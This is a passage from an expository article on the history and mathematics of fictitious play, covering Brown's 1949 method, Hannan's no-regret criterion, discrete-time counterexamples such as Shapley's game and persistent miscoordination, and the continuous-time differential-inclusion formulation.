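# Continuous-time fictitious play, differential inclusions and Hannan consistency

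## Fictitious play and Hannan's no-regret requirement, 1949 to 1957

Fictitious play is a rule for playing the same game repeatedly. At each stage, a player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a forecast and chooses the action that would do best against them. George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed it in 1949 as a way of computing solutions to games. Economists later adopted it as a model of learning, and computer scientists know it as "follow the leader". In 1957 the statistician James Hannan set a standard for such rules: over a long run, a player should earn about as much as the best single action would have earned, whatever the opponent does. Whether fictitious play meets this standard depends on whether play proceeds in separate stages or in continuous time, and game theorists took about half a century to work out why.

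### Games, beliefs and best replies

A two-player game in matrix form consists of a list of actions for each player and a table of payoffs. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where they meet fixes what each receives. In a zero-sum game one number per cell is enough, because the column player pays that amount to the row player. Here is a small example, with the payments to the row player:

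| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

A mixed action is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as Left with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3. A pure action puts all the probability in one place. A belief is a forecast of the opponent's next action, and it has the same form as a mixed action. If $A$ is the payoff matrix and $y$ is the row player's belief, then row $i$ has the expected payoff

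$$(Ay)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_j .$$

A best reply to $y$ is an action with the highest expected payoff. When several actions tie, every mixture of them is also a best reply. In the example, a row player who assigns probability $q$ to Left expects a payoff of $2q$ from Top and $1-q$ from Bottom. Top is the best reply when $q$ is above 1/3, and Bottom is the best reply when $q$ is below it. At 1/3, every mixture of the two is a best reply.

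In fictitious play, the row player's belief after $n$ stages is $y_n$, the vector of fractions of those stages in which the column player chose each column. At stage $n+1$ the row player chooses a pure best reply to $y_n$. The first action is arbitrary, and so is the choice among tied best replies.

Suppose both players follow this rule and start with Bottom and Left. Before stage 2 the row player has seen only Left, against which Top yields 2 and Bottom yields 0, so the row player moves to Top. The column player, who wants the payment to be small, has seen only Bottom, against which Left yields 0 and Right yields 1, so the column player stays with Left. Before stage 3 the row player has seen Left twice and stays with Top. The column player has seen Bottom once and Top once, expects to pay 1 with Left and 1/2 with Right, and switches to Right. Before stage 4 the row player's belief is 2/3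 Left and 1/3 Right. Top's expected payoff is 4/3 and Bottom's is 1/3, so the row player plays Top again. The column player's belief is 2/3 Top, so Right again has the lower expected payment.

In this example the players choose simultaneously, as they do in almost all later work. Brown had players take turns, so the second player could already count the first player's latest action. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, pointed out that the players alternate in both of Brown's accounts, the 1949 report and a 1951 chapter on fictitious play, and that later authors dropped this detail without comment. The order of play can matter for proofs in some games outside the zero-sum class, but it does not affect the questions about regret below.

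### What Brown wanted it for

Brown was interested in computation. A solution of a zero-sum game is a pair of mixed actions, each a best reply to the other, and the average payment under a solution is the value of the game. In the example's solution, the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Left, each with probability 1/3, and the value is 2/3. A line of algebra is enough to solve a two-by-two game, but solving a large one was a serious problem in 1949. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities* (1949), Brown connected this problem to linear programming, since anyone who could solve large games could also solve large linear programs, which ask for the minimum of a linear function subject to linear inequalities.

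The procedure is based on an imagined statistician who knows no game theory, faces the same game repeatedly, and each time plays whatever is "best against past history". Brown set two such statisticians against each other. Their frequencies of play give lower and upper bounds on the value at every step. After the four stages above, the row player has chosen Top three times out of four, and someone who mixed in those proportions would receive at least 1/4 on average against any column. The column player has used each column half the time, and someone who did that would lose at most 1 on average against any row. So the value lies between 1/4 and 1. The difference between the bounds is the duality gap, and when it reaches zero the frequencies are a solution.

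The method was attractive because each step took little computation. The computer adds one row and one column of the matrix to two running totals and finds the largest and smallest entries, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of rows and columns. Brown wrote that existing methods scaled worse. Staff at Harvard's computation laboratory estimated that their Mark III machine could do 1,000 steps on a 40-by-40 matrix in well under an hour. Brown attached a worksheet of 25 steps for a game with four rows and three columns, in which the gap shrank roughly like $1/n$ even though the starting row was deliberately bad. Brown conjectured that this rate holds in general and does not depend essentially on the size of the matrix, but acknowledged that almost nothing was proved and that a $1/n$ rate is "painful" for anyone who needs high accuracy. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method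 of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap goes to zero but did not prove the rate.

In the October 1949 paper, Brown bases the conjectured rate on experience with the method and on the study of "a related system of differential equations", which the paper does not write out. Berger credits Brown with the first description of continuous-time fictitious play and places it in an earlier RAND report of the same year, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). RAND's abstract of a six-page memorandum with that title is consistent with this, since it lists "various systems of differential equations for a symmetric game" and then related difference equations for digital computation. So the continuous version is as old as the discrete one. It is easy to confuse with the differential equation that Brown and John von Neumann published in 1950, which Gait discusses in *Stability in the Gaming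 Equation* (1980). That equation also leads to solutions of symmetric games, but the players' mixtures drift smoothly towards better-than-average actions instead of heading straight for a best reply.

### Regret

Brown's bracket measures how close two cooperating calculators have come to a solution. Hannan's question concerned one player, who may be facing anybody. Let $i_m$ and $j_m$ be the row and column that the players choose at stage $m$. The cumulative payoff of row $i$ is what that row would have earned if the player had used it at every stage so far, against the columns that the opponent actually chose:

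$$S_n(i)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A_{i\,j_m}.$$

Regret is the average payoff of the best fixed row in hindsight, minus the average payoff the player received:

$$r_n=\frac1n\Big[\max_i S_n(i)-\sum_{m=1}^{n}A_{i_m j_m}\Big].$$

The quantity in square brackets is the total regret. Since $S_n(i)/n$ equals $(Ay_n)_i$, the best reply to the current belief is the row with the highest cumulative payoff, which is where the name "follow the leader" comes from. For the four stages worked out above, the row player's account looks like this:

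| Stage | Actions | Received | Cumulative payoff of Top | Cumulative payoff of Bottom | Received in total | Total regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom, Left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Top, Left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Top, Right | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Top, Right | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

The bad first move creates a regret of 2. The total regret then stays the same while the leading row keeps its lead, because that row's cumulative payoff and the player's total payoff grow by the same amount at every stage. The column player keeps choosing Right, and after stage 6 Top and Bottom are tied at a cumulative payoff of 4, so the rule allows either. A row player who picks Bottom at stage 7 receives 1 and keeps the total regret at 2, while one who picks Top receives nothing and raises it to 3. After the first move, fictitious play adds regret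 only at stages like this one, when the row just played falls behind.

### Hannan's theorem

Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, and made some forecasts by searching the records for similar days and predicting what had usually followed. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), by Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, Hannan agreed that this was something like play against the past. In 1957 Hannan published a theorem that in a finite game a player has a randomised rule whose regret vanishes against every opponent. *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, Gilliland's thesis from Hannan's department, shows that the regret is of order $1/\sqrt n$, uniformly over all sequences of the opponent's actions. Like Brown's rule, Hannan's responds to the opponent's past frequencies, but with a smoothed best reply instead of an exact one. David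 Blackwell had reached the same kind of guarantee in 1956 through a theorem about steering the long-run average of vector-valued payoffs into a chosen set.

The modern form of the requirement is Hannan consistency. A rule is Hannan consistent if, against every opponent,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} r_n\le 0$$

with probability one. The opponent may know the rule and the whole history of play, but not the outcome of the random draw that the player is about to make. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi trace the name to a 2001 paper by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, and put the long neglect of the 1957 result down partly to Hannan's cryptic style and notation. Other writers found versions of it independently in the 1990s. "No regret" and "universal consistency" mean the same thing.

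The randomisation is essential. If the row player in the example uses a deterministic rule, the column player can work out each action in advance, choosing Right against Top and Left against Bottom. The row player then receives nothing at any stage. If the column player chose Left in a fraction $q$ of the stages, the better of the two rows would have earned, on average, the larger of $2q$ and $1-q$, which is at least 2/3. The regret therefore never falls below 2/3. *Conditional Universal Consistency* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) gives the general form of this argument and concludes that Brown's classical fictitious play is not universally consistent, because it is deterministic apart from ties.

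Hannan consistency is in some ways a weak requirement. If a player earns 1 for correctly guessing heads or tails and the opponent strictly alternates between them, consistency only requires the player to be right half the time, as Fudenberg and Levine observe. No fixed guess does better, although a player who noticed the pattern could be right every time. Regret is also calculated with the opponent's actions held fixed, so it ignores how the opponent would have responded to different play. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects therefore has no regret against any opponent, even though steady cooperation would have earned far more against one who copies the player's previous move.

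### Three claims about fictitious play

People who say that fictitious play "converges" or "works" may mean any of three things, and proving one often does not help to prove the others.

They may mean that beliefs converge to an equilibrium, a pair of mixed actions that are best replies to each other. Robinson proved this for zero-sum games, where equilibria and solutions coincide, but it fails in general. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) gives a game with three actions per player in which the beliefs cycle around the equilibrium. Even when beliefs do converge, this may reveal little about payoffs, because beliefs depend only on the marginals (each player's own action frequencies), while payoffs depend on the joint play (how often each pair of actions occurs). *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics* (Sorin, 2011) illustrates this with a game that pays the row player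 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they do not. If play alternates between the two matching pairs, each player uses each action half the time and the row player averages 1. If it alternates between the two mismatching pairs, the frequencies are the same but the row player averages 0, with a regret of 1/2.

Or they may mean that regret vanishes along a particular path of play. In the table above, the row player's regret falls from 2 to 1/2 in four stages against a column player who also follows Brown's rule. This fall depends on the opponent. Against the column player who predicts, the same row player using the same rule has a regret of at least 2/3 at every stage. Regret can also vanish on a path where beliefs never settle. In Shapley's game the players stay on each pair of actions for longer and longer stretches, so the average loss from switching tends to zero.

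Hannan consistency is a unilateral property: a player who follows a Hannan-consistent rule has vanishing regret against every opponent. Simulations of two fictitious players cannot establish it, however many games one tries, because they never include an opponent who tries to exploit the rule.

Brown's discrete rule therefore fails Hannan's requirement, because an opponent can predict the next move. Dividing each stage into two or even a thousand pieces does not help the row player in the example, since an opponent who predicts the moves can still hold the average payoff to zero and the regret above 2/3. In continuous time, however, the sums in the definition of regret become integrals, and the player adjusts to the record at every instant. Sorin gives a short proof that a player who follows the continuous-time rule has a regret of exactly $C/t$ at time $t$, for some constant $C$. The proof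 assumes nothing about the opponent.

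## Counterexamples in discrete time, from Shapley's game to persistent miscoordination

A sequence of payoffs fixed in advance can cause lasting regret in fictitious play, even without an opponent who predicts each move. Two fictitious players can also cause each other lasting regret, though only in special games. In each case, the regret depends on how often the leading action changes and how much the player loses each time it does.

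### A sequence of payoffs that defeats the rule

Suppose that a player has two actions. They pay 1/2 and 0 at stage 1, 0 and 1 at stage 2, and 1 and 0 at stage 3. From then on the payoffs alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). An opponent with three columns can produce this list by playing one column once and then going back and forth between the other two, without looking at what the player does. If a fictitious player happens to open with action 1, the first five stages look like this:

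| Stage | Payoffs of actions 1 and 2 | Action played | Received | Cumulative payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 3/2, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/2, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 5/2, 2 |

From stage 2 onwards, the action in the lead always yields 0 at the next stage, while the other action yields 1 and goes ahead by 1/2. The player switches one stage too late each time, and so earns nothing after stage 1. The better of the two fixed actions has earned exactly $n/2$ after $n$ stages, so the regret is $1/2-1/(2n)$, which tends to 1/2. A player who tossed a coin at every stage would have earned about 1/2 per stage and had almost no regret.

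Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a survey for economists, uses an example of this type and then quantifies the weakness of deterministic rules that Fudenberg and Levine pointed out. With $k$ actions, an opponent who predicts the player's next action can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the player earns nothing. Over $n$ stages the player must have chosen some action at most $n/k$ times, and always playing that action would have earned at least $n-n/k$. The average regret per stage is therefore at least $1-1/k$, which is 1/2 with two actions and larger with more actions.

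The argument assumes that the opponent can set the payoffs freely, which is not true of every game. If one row is best against every column, a player who always chooses it has no regret and needs no randomness. The theorem rules out only deterministic rules that work in all games. It also depends on the opponent being hostile, or at least unlucky for the player. When each stage's payoffs come independently from one unknown distribution, follow the leader is an optimal rule, as Hartline notes. Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, call the failure of follow the leader in the hostile case well known and refer readers to an exercise in a 2006 book by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

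### Where the regret comes from

A short calculation shows exactly where a fictitious player's regret arises. Let $M_m=\max_i S_m(i)$ be the highest cumulative payoff after stage $m$, with $M_0=0$. The player's payoff at stage $m$ is the amount by which the cumulative payoff of the chosen action $i_m$ grows during that stage:

$$S_m(i_m)-S_{m-1}(i_m).$$

Fictitious play chooses an action that leads before the stage, so $S_{m-1}(i_m)=M_{m-1}$, and the payoff at stage $m$ is $S_m(i_m)-M_{m-1}$. Total regret is $M_n$ minus the sum of these payoffs. Since $M_n$ is itself the sum of the increases $M_m-M_{m-1}$, the terms in $M_{m-1}$ cancel, and

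$$n\,r_n=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[M_m-S_m(i_m)\big].$$

Sorin uses the same rearrangement in a proof about zero-sum games. Each term is a switching loss, the amount by which the action just played trails the best action at the end of the stage. It is positive only if another action has overtaken the one played, in which case the player switches at the next stage. For the hostile sequence, the switching loss is 0 at stage 1 and 1/2 at every later stage, so the total regret is $(n-1)/2$.

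No term in the sum can be negative, so a fictitious player's regret is never below zero, which means that fictitious play never earns more than the best fixed action in hindsight. Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997) prove this as the "Rosy Theorem" in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes* and interpret it psychologically. The quantity $M_n/n$ is the payoff that the player expects at the next stage, given the current belief, so regret is the difference between this expected payoff and the player's average payoff so far. A fictitious player is therefore always optimistic. If the regret tends to zero, the optimism proves realistic, and Monderer and colleagues call the process "belief affirming".

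The identity also limits how large the regret can be. Before stage $m$ no action was ahead of the one the player chose, so afterwards that action can trail by at most $D$, the largest difference between two payoffs in the same column. If the player has switched $K_n$ times during the first $n$ stages, then

$$0\le r_n\le \frac{D\,(K_n+1)}{n}.$$

The extra 1 covers a loss at stage $n$, since the switch that this loss causes comes only at stage $n+1$. So regret vanishes whenever the share of stages with a switch tends to zero. Monderer and colleagues proved this result and note that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved it independently in 1994. A player who follows the rule cannot guarantee that switches become rare, because an opponent may be able to force one at almost every stage.

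Rare switching is sufficient but not necessary, because a switch at an exact tie adds no regret. If the payoffs to the two actions run (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and so on, the actions are level after every even stage. A player who starts with action 1 and changes action at each tie switches every other stage and has no regret after any stage.

Hartline's survey describes a comparison called "be the leader", in which a player sees each stage's payoffs before choosing and always picks the action that will lead once the stage is over. This player earns at least as much as the best fixed action, because the leader's payoff at a stage is never smaller than the increase in $M$. Fictitious play makes the same choices one stage late, and all of its regret comes from that delay.

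### Shapley's game

Shapley's three-by-three game, with its endless cycle of beliefs, meets the condition of rare switching. Here is a version with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1. Suppose instead that they start with Row 1 and Column 2. The row player receives 2 and has no reason to move. The column player receives 1 and could get 2 from Column 3, so moves there. Now the row player would do better with Row 2 and moves there after a while, which gives the column player a reason to go to Column 1. Play cycles through the six off-diagonal cells and never reaches the diagonal.

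It is easy to follow the process by hand. If players who are indifferent stay where they are, play goes as follows:

| Cell (row, column) | Stages spent there | Last of these stages | Row player's total regret | Row player's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 2, 1 | 24 | 37 | 2 | 0.054 |
| 3, 1 | 63 | 100 | 2 | 0.020 |
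| 3, 2 | 162 | 262 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 1, 2 | 414 | 676 | 3 | 0.004 |

The runs get longer because a new favourite has to make up its deficit before it can take over. Sorin's account of the game gives a lower bound on this growth. Let $a$ be the larger payoff and $b$ the smaller one. Row 1 gains $a$ per stage on Row 2 during the run at (1, 2), and Row 2 gains back $a-b$ per stage during the run at (1, 3). Row 2 was not ahead when the run at (1, 2) began, so the run at (1, 3) must last at least $a/(a-b)$ times as long. The same argument applies to every later run. With payoffs of 2 and 1 the factor is at least 2, and in the table it settles at about 2.55.

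Since the runs grow geometrically, the number of switches and the total regret grow only like the logarithm of $n$. After 676 stages the row player has switched three times, losing 1 each time. The beliefs, however, never converge. The column player has used Column 1 in 87% of the first 100 stages and Column 2 in 85% of the first 676, so the row player's forecast keeps swinging between the two columns.

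Monderer and colleagues use the Rosy Theorem to give a very short proof, for all payoffs $a>b>0$, that the beliefs cannot converge. If the beliefs did converge, they would have to converge to the equilibrium, where each player expects $(a+b)/3$. Average payoffs cannot exceed expected payoffs in the limit, so the two players together would average at most $2(a+b)/3$. But their payoffs sum to $a+b$ at every stage, because they never play on the diagonal. In the numerical example, the row player has averaged 1.72 by stage 676 and the column player 1.28, both above the equilibrium payoff of 1.

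### Two players who always miss each other

The reverse can also happen: beliefs can converge to an equilibrium while regret does not vanish. Monderer and colleagues show that fictitious play can itself produce a run of mismatches like the one in Sorin's matching game, here with a payoff of 1 to both players when they match. Call the actions L and R, and suppose that the row player starts with L and the column player with R. Each then imitates the other, so they play R and L and mismatch again. Each has now seen both actions once and is indifferent. If both repeat their last action at every tie, they switch at every second stage, always together, and never match. Both beliefs converge to one half, which is an equilibrium, and both players expect to earn about 1/2 per stage while receiving nothing.

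This example relies on the way the players break ties. If they tossed coins when indifferent, they would soon choose the same action and would then stay with it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, remove the ties by changing the payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

The row player prefers to meet at R, and the column player prefers to meet at L. Suppose that they start with (L, R), where the row player's action comes first:

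| Stage | Actions played | Row player's cumulative payoff of L | Row player's cumulative payoff of R | Received so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, R | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | R, L | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | R, L | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | L, R | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5 | R, L | 3 | 2.83 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 6 | L, R | 3 | 4.24 | 0 | 0.71 |

Suppose that the players have so far chosen (L, R) in $a$ stages and (R, L) in $b$ stages. For the row player, L would have earned $b$ and R would have earned $\sqrt2\,a$. For the column player, L would have earned $\sqrt2\,a$ and R would have earned $b$. If $\sqrt2\,a$ is larger, the row player chooses R and the column player chooses L. If $b$ is larger, the row player chooses L and the column player chooses R. Either way, they fail to coordinate. A tie would require $\sqrt2=b/a$, which is impossible because $\sqrt2$ is irrational.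 Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that allowing the players to mix would not help, since each has a single best reply at every stage.

The regret follows directly. Neither player ever receives anything, so each player's regret is the larger of $\sqrt2\,a$ and $b$, divided by $n=a+b$. If $q=a/n$ is the share of stages at (L, R), that is the larger of $\sqrt2\,q$ and $1-q$. The two are equal at $q=1/(1+\sqrt2)$, and at every other value of $q$ the larger of them is higher. So the regret stays above

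$$\frac{\sqrt2}{1+\sqrt2}\approx 0.586$$

at every stage, and it converges to this number because $\sqrt2\,a$ and $b$ never differ by more than $\sqrt2$. The beliefs converge to the game's mixed equilibrium. There each player expects 0.586 per stage, which is what the two fictitious players go on expecting while they receive nothing. Each of them switches after about 83 stages in every 100, so the condition of rare switching fails badly.

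Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, had already used an example of this kind to object to judging learning by frequencies alone. In their game the players receive 2 and 1 in one off-diagonal cell, 1 and 2 in the other, and nothing on the diagonal. The irrational number is in the initial beliefs instead of the payoffs. Two players with the same initial weights always choose a diagonal cell, top-left two-thirds of the time and bottom-right one-third. Someone who knew only each player's separate frequencies would expect them to reach an off-diagonal cell in four stages out of nine, but they never do. Fudenberg and Kreps doubted that real players would overlook such a striking pattern. They concluded that learning a mixed equilibrium should mean that the players' intended behaviour converges, not only their past frequencies.

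### How fragile the miscoordination is

The lock-in between two fictitious players is rare in games with two actions each. In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner (1997) credit the objection to Fudenberg and Kreps (1993) and Peyton Young (1993). They studied games in which the players earn something only when their actions match, and proved that in almost every such two-by-two game, two fictitious players eventually coordinate and then keep doing so, whatever their initial beliefs. The result assumes that an indifferent player chooses each best reply with positive probability.

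Suppose the players never meet. Then the row player chooses the first action exactly when the column player chooses the second, so these two actions have equal frequencies. Beliefs in these games converge to the mixed equilibrium, so the equilibrium must give the same probability to the row player's first action and the column player's second action. Most games lack this property, so in them the players must meet. The game with $\sqrt2$ has it, since both probabilities are $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.414. Fudenberg and Kreps acknowledged that their example was also exceptional among two-by-two games.

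Even in the $\sqrt2$ game, the players miscoordinate forever only if their initial beliefs match exactly. If the row player starts with a small bias, as if they had already seen the column player choose L for 0.05 of a stage, and play again opens with (L, R), the first 41 stages are unchanged. In those stages the players choose (L, R) 17 times and (R, L) 24 times, and $17\sqrt2$ is about 24.04. At stage 42, the column player finds L ahead of R by 24.04 to 24 and chooses L. The row player, because of the bias, finds L ahead by 24.05 to 24.04 and also chooses L, so they coordinate.

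Fudenberg and Kreps show that once fictitious players reach a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by changing action alone, they never leave it. The players therefore earn 1 and $\sqrt2$ at every stage from stage 42 onwards. Their total regrets stay at about 24, so their average regrets fall like $24/n$. A smaller bias only delays the meeting, because the difference $\sqrt2\,a-b$ keeps moving between $-1$ and $\sqrt2$ and eventually comes arbitrarily close to zero on both sides. If the players' biases differ by $\varepsilon$, the players meet after on the order of $2.4/\varepsilon$ stages.

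The game with equal payoffs of 1 behaves differently. Monderer and colleagues remark that almost all mixed initial beliefs remove the problem, and Sela and Herreiner say that players with rational beliefs and payoffs always end up coordinating. The following example contradicts both remarks. Suppose the row player starts with a belief of 3/4 that the column player will choose L, the column player starts with a belief of 1/4 that the row player will choose L, and each belief counts as one stage of experience. The row player chooses L and the column player R. The row player now has a weight of 0.75 on L and 1.25 on R and moves to R, while the column player has a weight of 1.25 on L and 0.75 on R and moves to L. At the next stage both move back, and they alternate for ever without a tie. This happens whenever one player initially leans towards L and the other towards R, which covers half of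 all pairs of initial beliefs. In this game a small change in beliefs need not end the miscoordination, but Sela and Herreiner's theorem implies that almost any change in the payoffs will.

A hostile opponent can cause lasting regret without such a coincidence. In the payoff sequence at the start of the section, one action leads the other by exactly 1/2 after every stage, so an initial bias smaller than 1/2 in either direction leaves the player's choices unchanged from stage 2 onwards. An opponent who predicts the player's moves can cause lasting regret whatever the player's initial beliefs. In the coordination games, the column player is not hostile and loses as much as the row player, and lasting regret is an exception when two fictitious players play a two-by-two game of this kind.

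### Larger coordination games

With more actions, both failures can occur together. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) describes two groups of academics who repeatedly announce a position on one of three doctrines, each of which has two versions. Both groups would most like to agree on the same version of the same doctrine. From a particular start, they always choose the same doctrine but different versions of it, which Foster and Young call a squabble. Each group tries to agree by copying the other's last announcement, so they swap versions and still disagree. After a while both groups move to the next doctrine and squabble there. The squabbles last 2, 14, 74 and 374 stages, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before, so the beliefs cycle for ever.

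The doctrines change more and more rarely, but the groups change versions at every stage, which keeps the regret high. Under Foster and Young's payoffs, the row group receives 6 at each stage of a squabble and would receive 24 if the two versions matched. At any late stage, the best fixed announcement would have averaged about 15, so the regret stays near 9. Foster and Young call the example "somewhat delicate". A slight change in the payoffs destroys it, and a single accidental agreement makes the groups agree from then on.

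Foster and Young's other example does not have this weakness. Two lovers, who may not communicate, each choose a pair of horses on a merry-go-round with an odd number of pairs, at least seven. If they choose the same pair, each gets 6. If they sit on opposite sides, they can still see each other, and one gets 5 and the other 4. Under fictitious play they can chase each other round the circle forever without sharing a pair. The beliefs never converge, just as in Shapley's game. But the length of a run more than doubles every two moves, so the number of moves grows only logarithmically with time and each lover's regret tends to zero, even though both would get more by riding side by side.

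## Fictitious play as a differential inclusion, 1991 to 1998

In continuous time, a player can switch as soon as another action becomes the best reply, and beliefs change continuously. Because an indifferent player has more than one best reply, game theorists write this process as a differential inclusion, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a set of allowed velocities instead of a single one.

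### From stages to continuous time

Let $x_n=(x_n^1,x_n^2)$ be the row and column players' frequencies of play after $n$ stages, each of which is the other player's belief. Let $BR(x)$ be the set of all pairs of mixed actions in which each player's part is a best reply to the other player's frequencies in $x$. If the players choose the pair of actions $a_{n+1}$ at the next stage, the new frequencies are $(n\,x_n+a_{n+1})/(n+1)$. Subtracting $x_n$ gives the change in beliefs, and since fictitious players choose $a_{n+1}$ from $BR(x_n)$,

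$$x_{n+1}-x_n\in\frac{1}{n+1}\big[BR(x_n)-x_n\big].$$

The bracket is the set of differences $a-x_n$ with $a$ in $BR(x_n)$. At each stage, beliefs move a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the way towards a best reply.

Now suppose that the players revise their actions every $h$ units of time. The frequencies at time $t+h$ combine $t$ units of past play with $h$ units of the new pair $a$, so

$$\frac{x(t+h)-x(t)}{h}=\frac{a-x(t)}{t+h}.$$

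As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes a velocity, and the result is continuous fictitious play:

$$\dot x(t)\in\frac1t\big[BR(x(t))-x(t)\big].$$

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk start the process at $t=1$, which avoids dividing by zero and makes the starting point $x(1)$ count as one unit of experience. Sorin calls the inclusion the "formal" counterpart of the discrete rule, because taking the limit does not prove that discrete play stays close to a continuous solution. A 2005 theorem establishes the link between discrete play and the continuous solutions.

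In continuous time, rearranging the inclusion gives the pair of actions in use at time $t$ as $x(t)+t\,\dot x(t)$. This pair can jump from one corner of the set of mixed actions to another, but the belief $x(t)$ is continuous because it averages over the whole past.

As long as each player has a single best reply, the path is easy to write down. If the best replies form the pure pair $e$ from time $t_0$ onwards, then

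$$x(t)=\frac{t_0}{t}\,x(t_0)+\Big(1-\frac{t_0}{t}\Big)e .$$

The beliefs move in a straight line towards $e$ and slow down as they approach it. Discrete fictitious play obeys the same formula at integer times, since $m$ further stages of $e$ after stage $n$ give the frequencies $(n\,x_n+m\,e)/(n+m)$. So while the actions don't change, a discrete player who starts from the same beliefs stays exactly on the continuous path. The two paths can diverge when the best reply changes, because the discrete player may overshoot the point of indifference before switching.

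### The logarithmic clock

The factor $1/t$ makes the process slow down as experience accumulates. A change of clock removes it. Let $s=\log t$ and $z(s)=x(e^s)$. By the chain rule $\dot z(s)=e^s\,\dot x(e^s)$, and the $e^s$ cancels the $1/t$, which leaves the best-reply dynamic:

$$\dot z(s)\in BR(z(s))-z(s).$$

The beliefs pass through the same points in the same order, and only the timing changes. Elapsed time grows by a factor of $e\approx2.72$ with each unit of $s$, so a quantity that falls like $1/t$ in ordinary time falls like $e^{-s}$ in the new time. In Shapley's game, where each run of play was about 2.55 times as long as the one before, every run takes about 0.94 units of $s$. The rule also no longer depends on time, so mathematicians can apply the standard theory of systems whose laws do not change over time.

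On this time scale, the path towards a pure pair $e$ is $z(s)=(1-e^{-s})\,e+e^{-s}z(0)$. Sandholm (2013) uses this form to construct solutions in *Technical Supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) uses a different time scale, on which both players move towards their best replies at a uniform speed and would reach them after one unit of time if those replies did not change.

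### The same inclusion for a population

The best-reply dynamic can also be interpreted without memory. In *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, Gilboa and Matsui (1991) imagined a large population whose members meet at random to play a game. Each person is too small to influence the others' behaviour and so ignores that possibility when choosing an action. In a short time, the same small fraction of each type of player notices the current pattern of behaviour and changes to a best reply. The pattern $z$, the share of people using each action, therefore drifts towards $BR(z)$. Economists call this process best response dynamics, a name that appears in the title of Matsui's 1992 article, *Best Response Dynamics and Socially Stable Strategies*.

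Gilboa and Matsui used a variant of the inclusion above. They doubted that people could ever recognise the exact behaviour of a whole society, so they had paths head for a best reply to some pattern within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and studied what remains possible as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. The handbook chapter *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* credits the differential-inclusion formulation to 1995 work by Josef Hofbauer. In the chapter's version, each person gets chances to revise at an average rate of one per unit of time, and switches to a current best reply at each one.

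Matsui (2019), in *Best Response Dynamics*, observes that the version without errors has the same mathematical definition as fictitious play, although the settings are very different. In fictitious play, a few players reply to the average of past behaviour, whereas in the population model a continuum of people reply to present behaviour. As a result, people in the population earn what the current pattern $z$ yields, but two players in fictitious play earn what their current actions yield, and those actions may be far from the frequencies in $z$.

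The step size also has a different origin in the two models. In Sorin's population model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population dies at each stage and is replaced by newcomers who play a best reply, so the pattern of play $z$ changes by $\varepsilon[BR(z)-z]$ per stage. Sorin finds it delicate to justify letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero, since its size depends on how long a stage is. Fictitious play does not have this difficulty, because its steps of $1/(n+1)$ shrink as the number of stages $n$ grows.

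### Why an ordinary differential equation will not do

An ordinary differential equation assigns one velocity to each point. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one solution from each starting point if the difference between the velocities at any two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Best replies violate this condition. In the two-by-two game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, the row player's best reply changes from Bottom to Top when the believed probability of Left passes 1/3. The row player's frequencies move towards opposite corners for beliefs on either side of 1/3, however close together those beliefs are.

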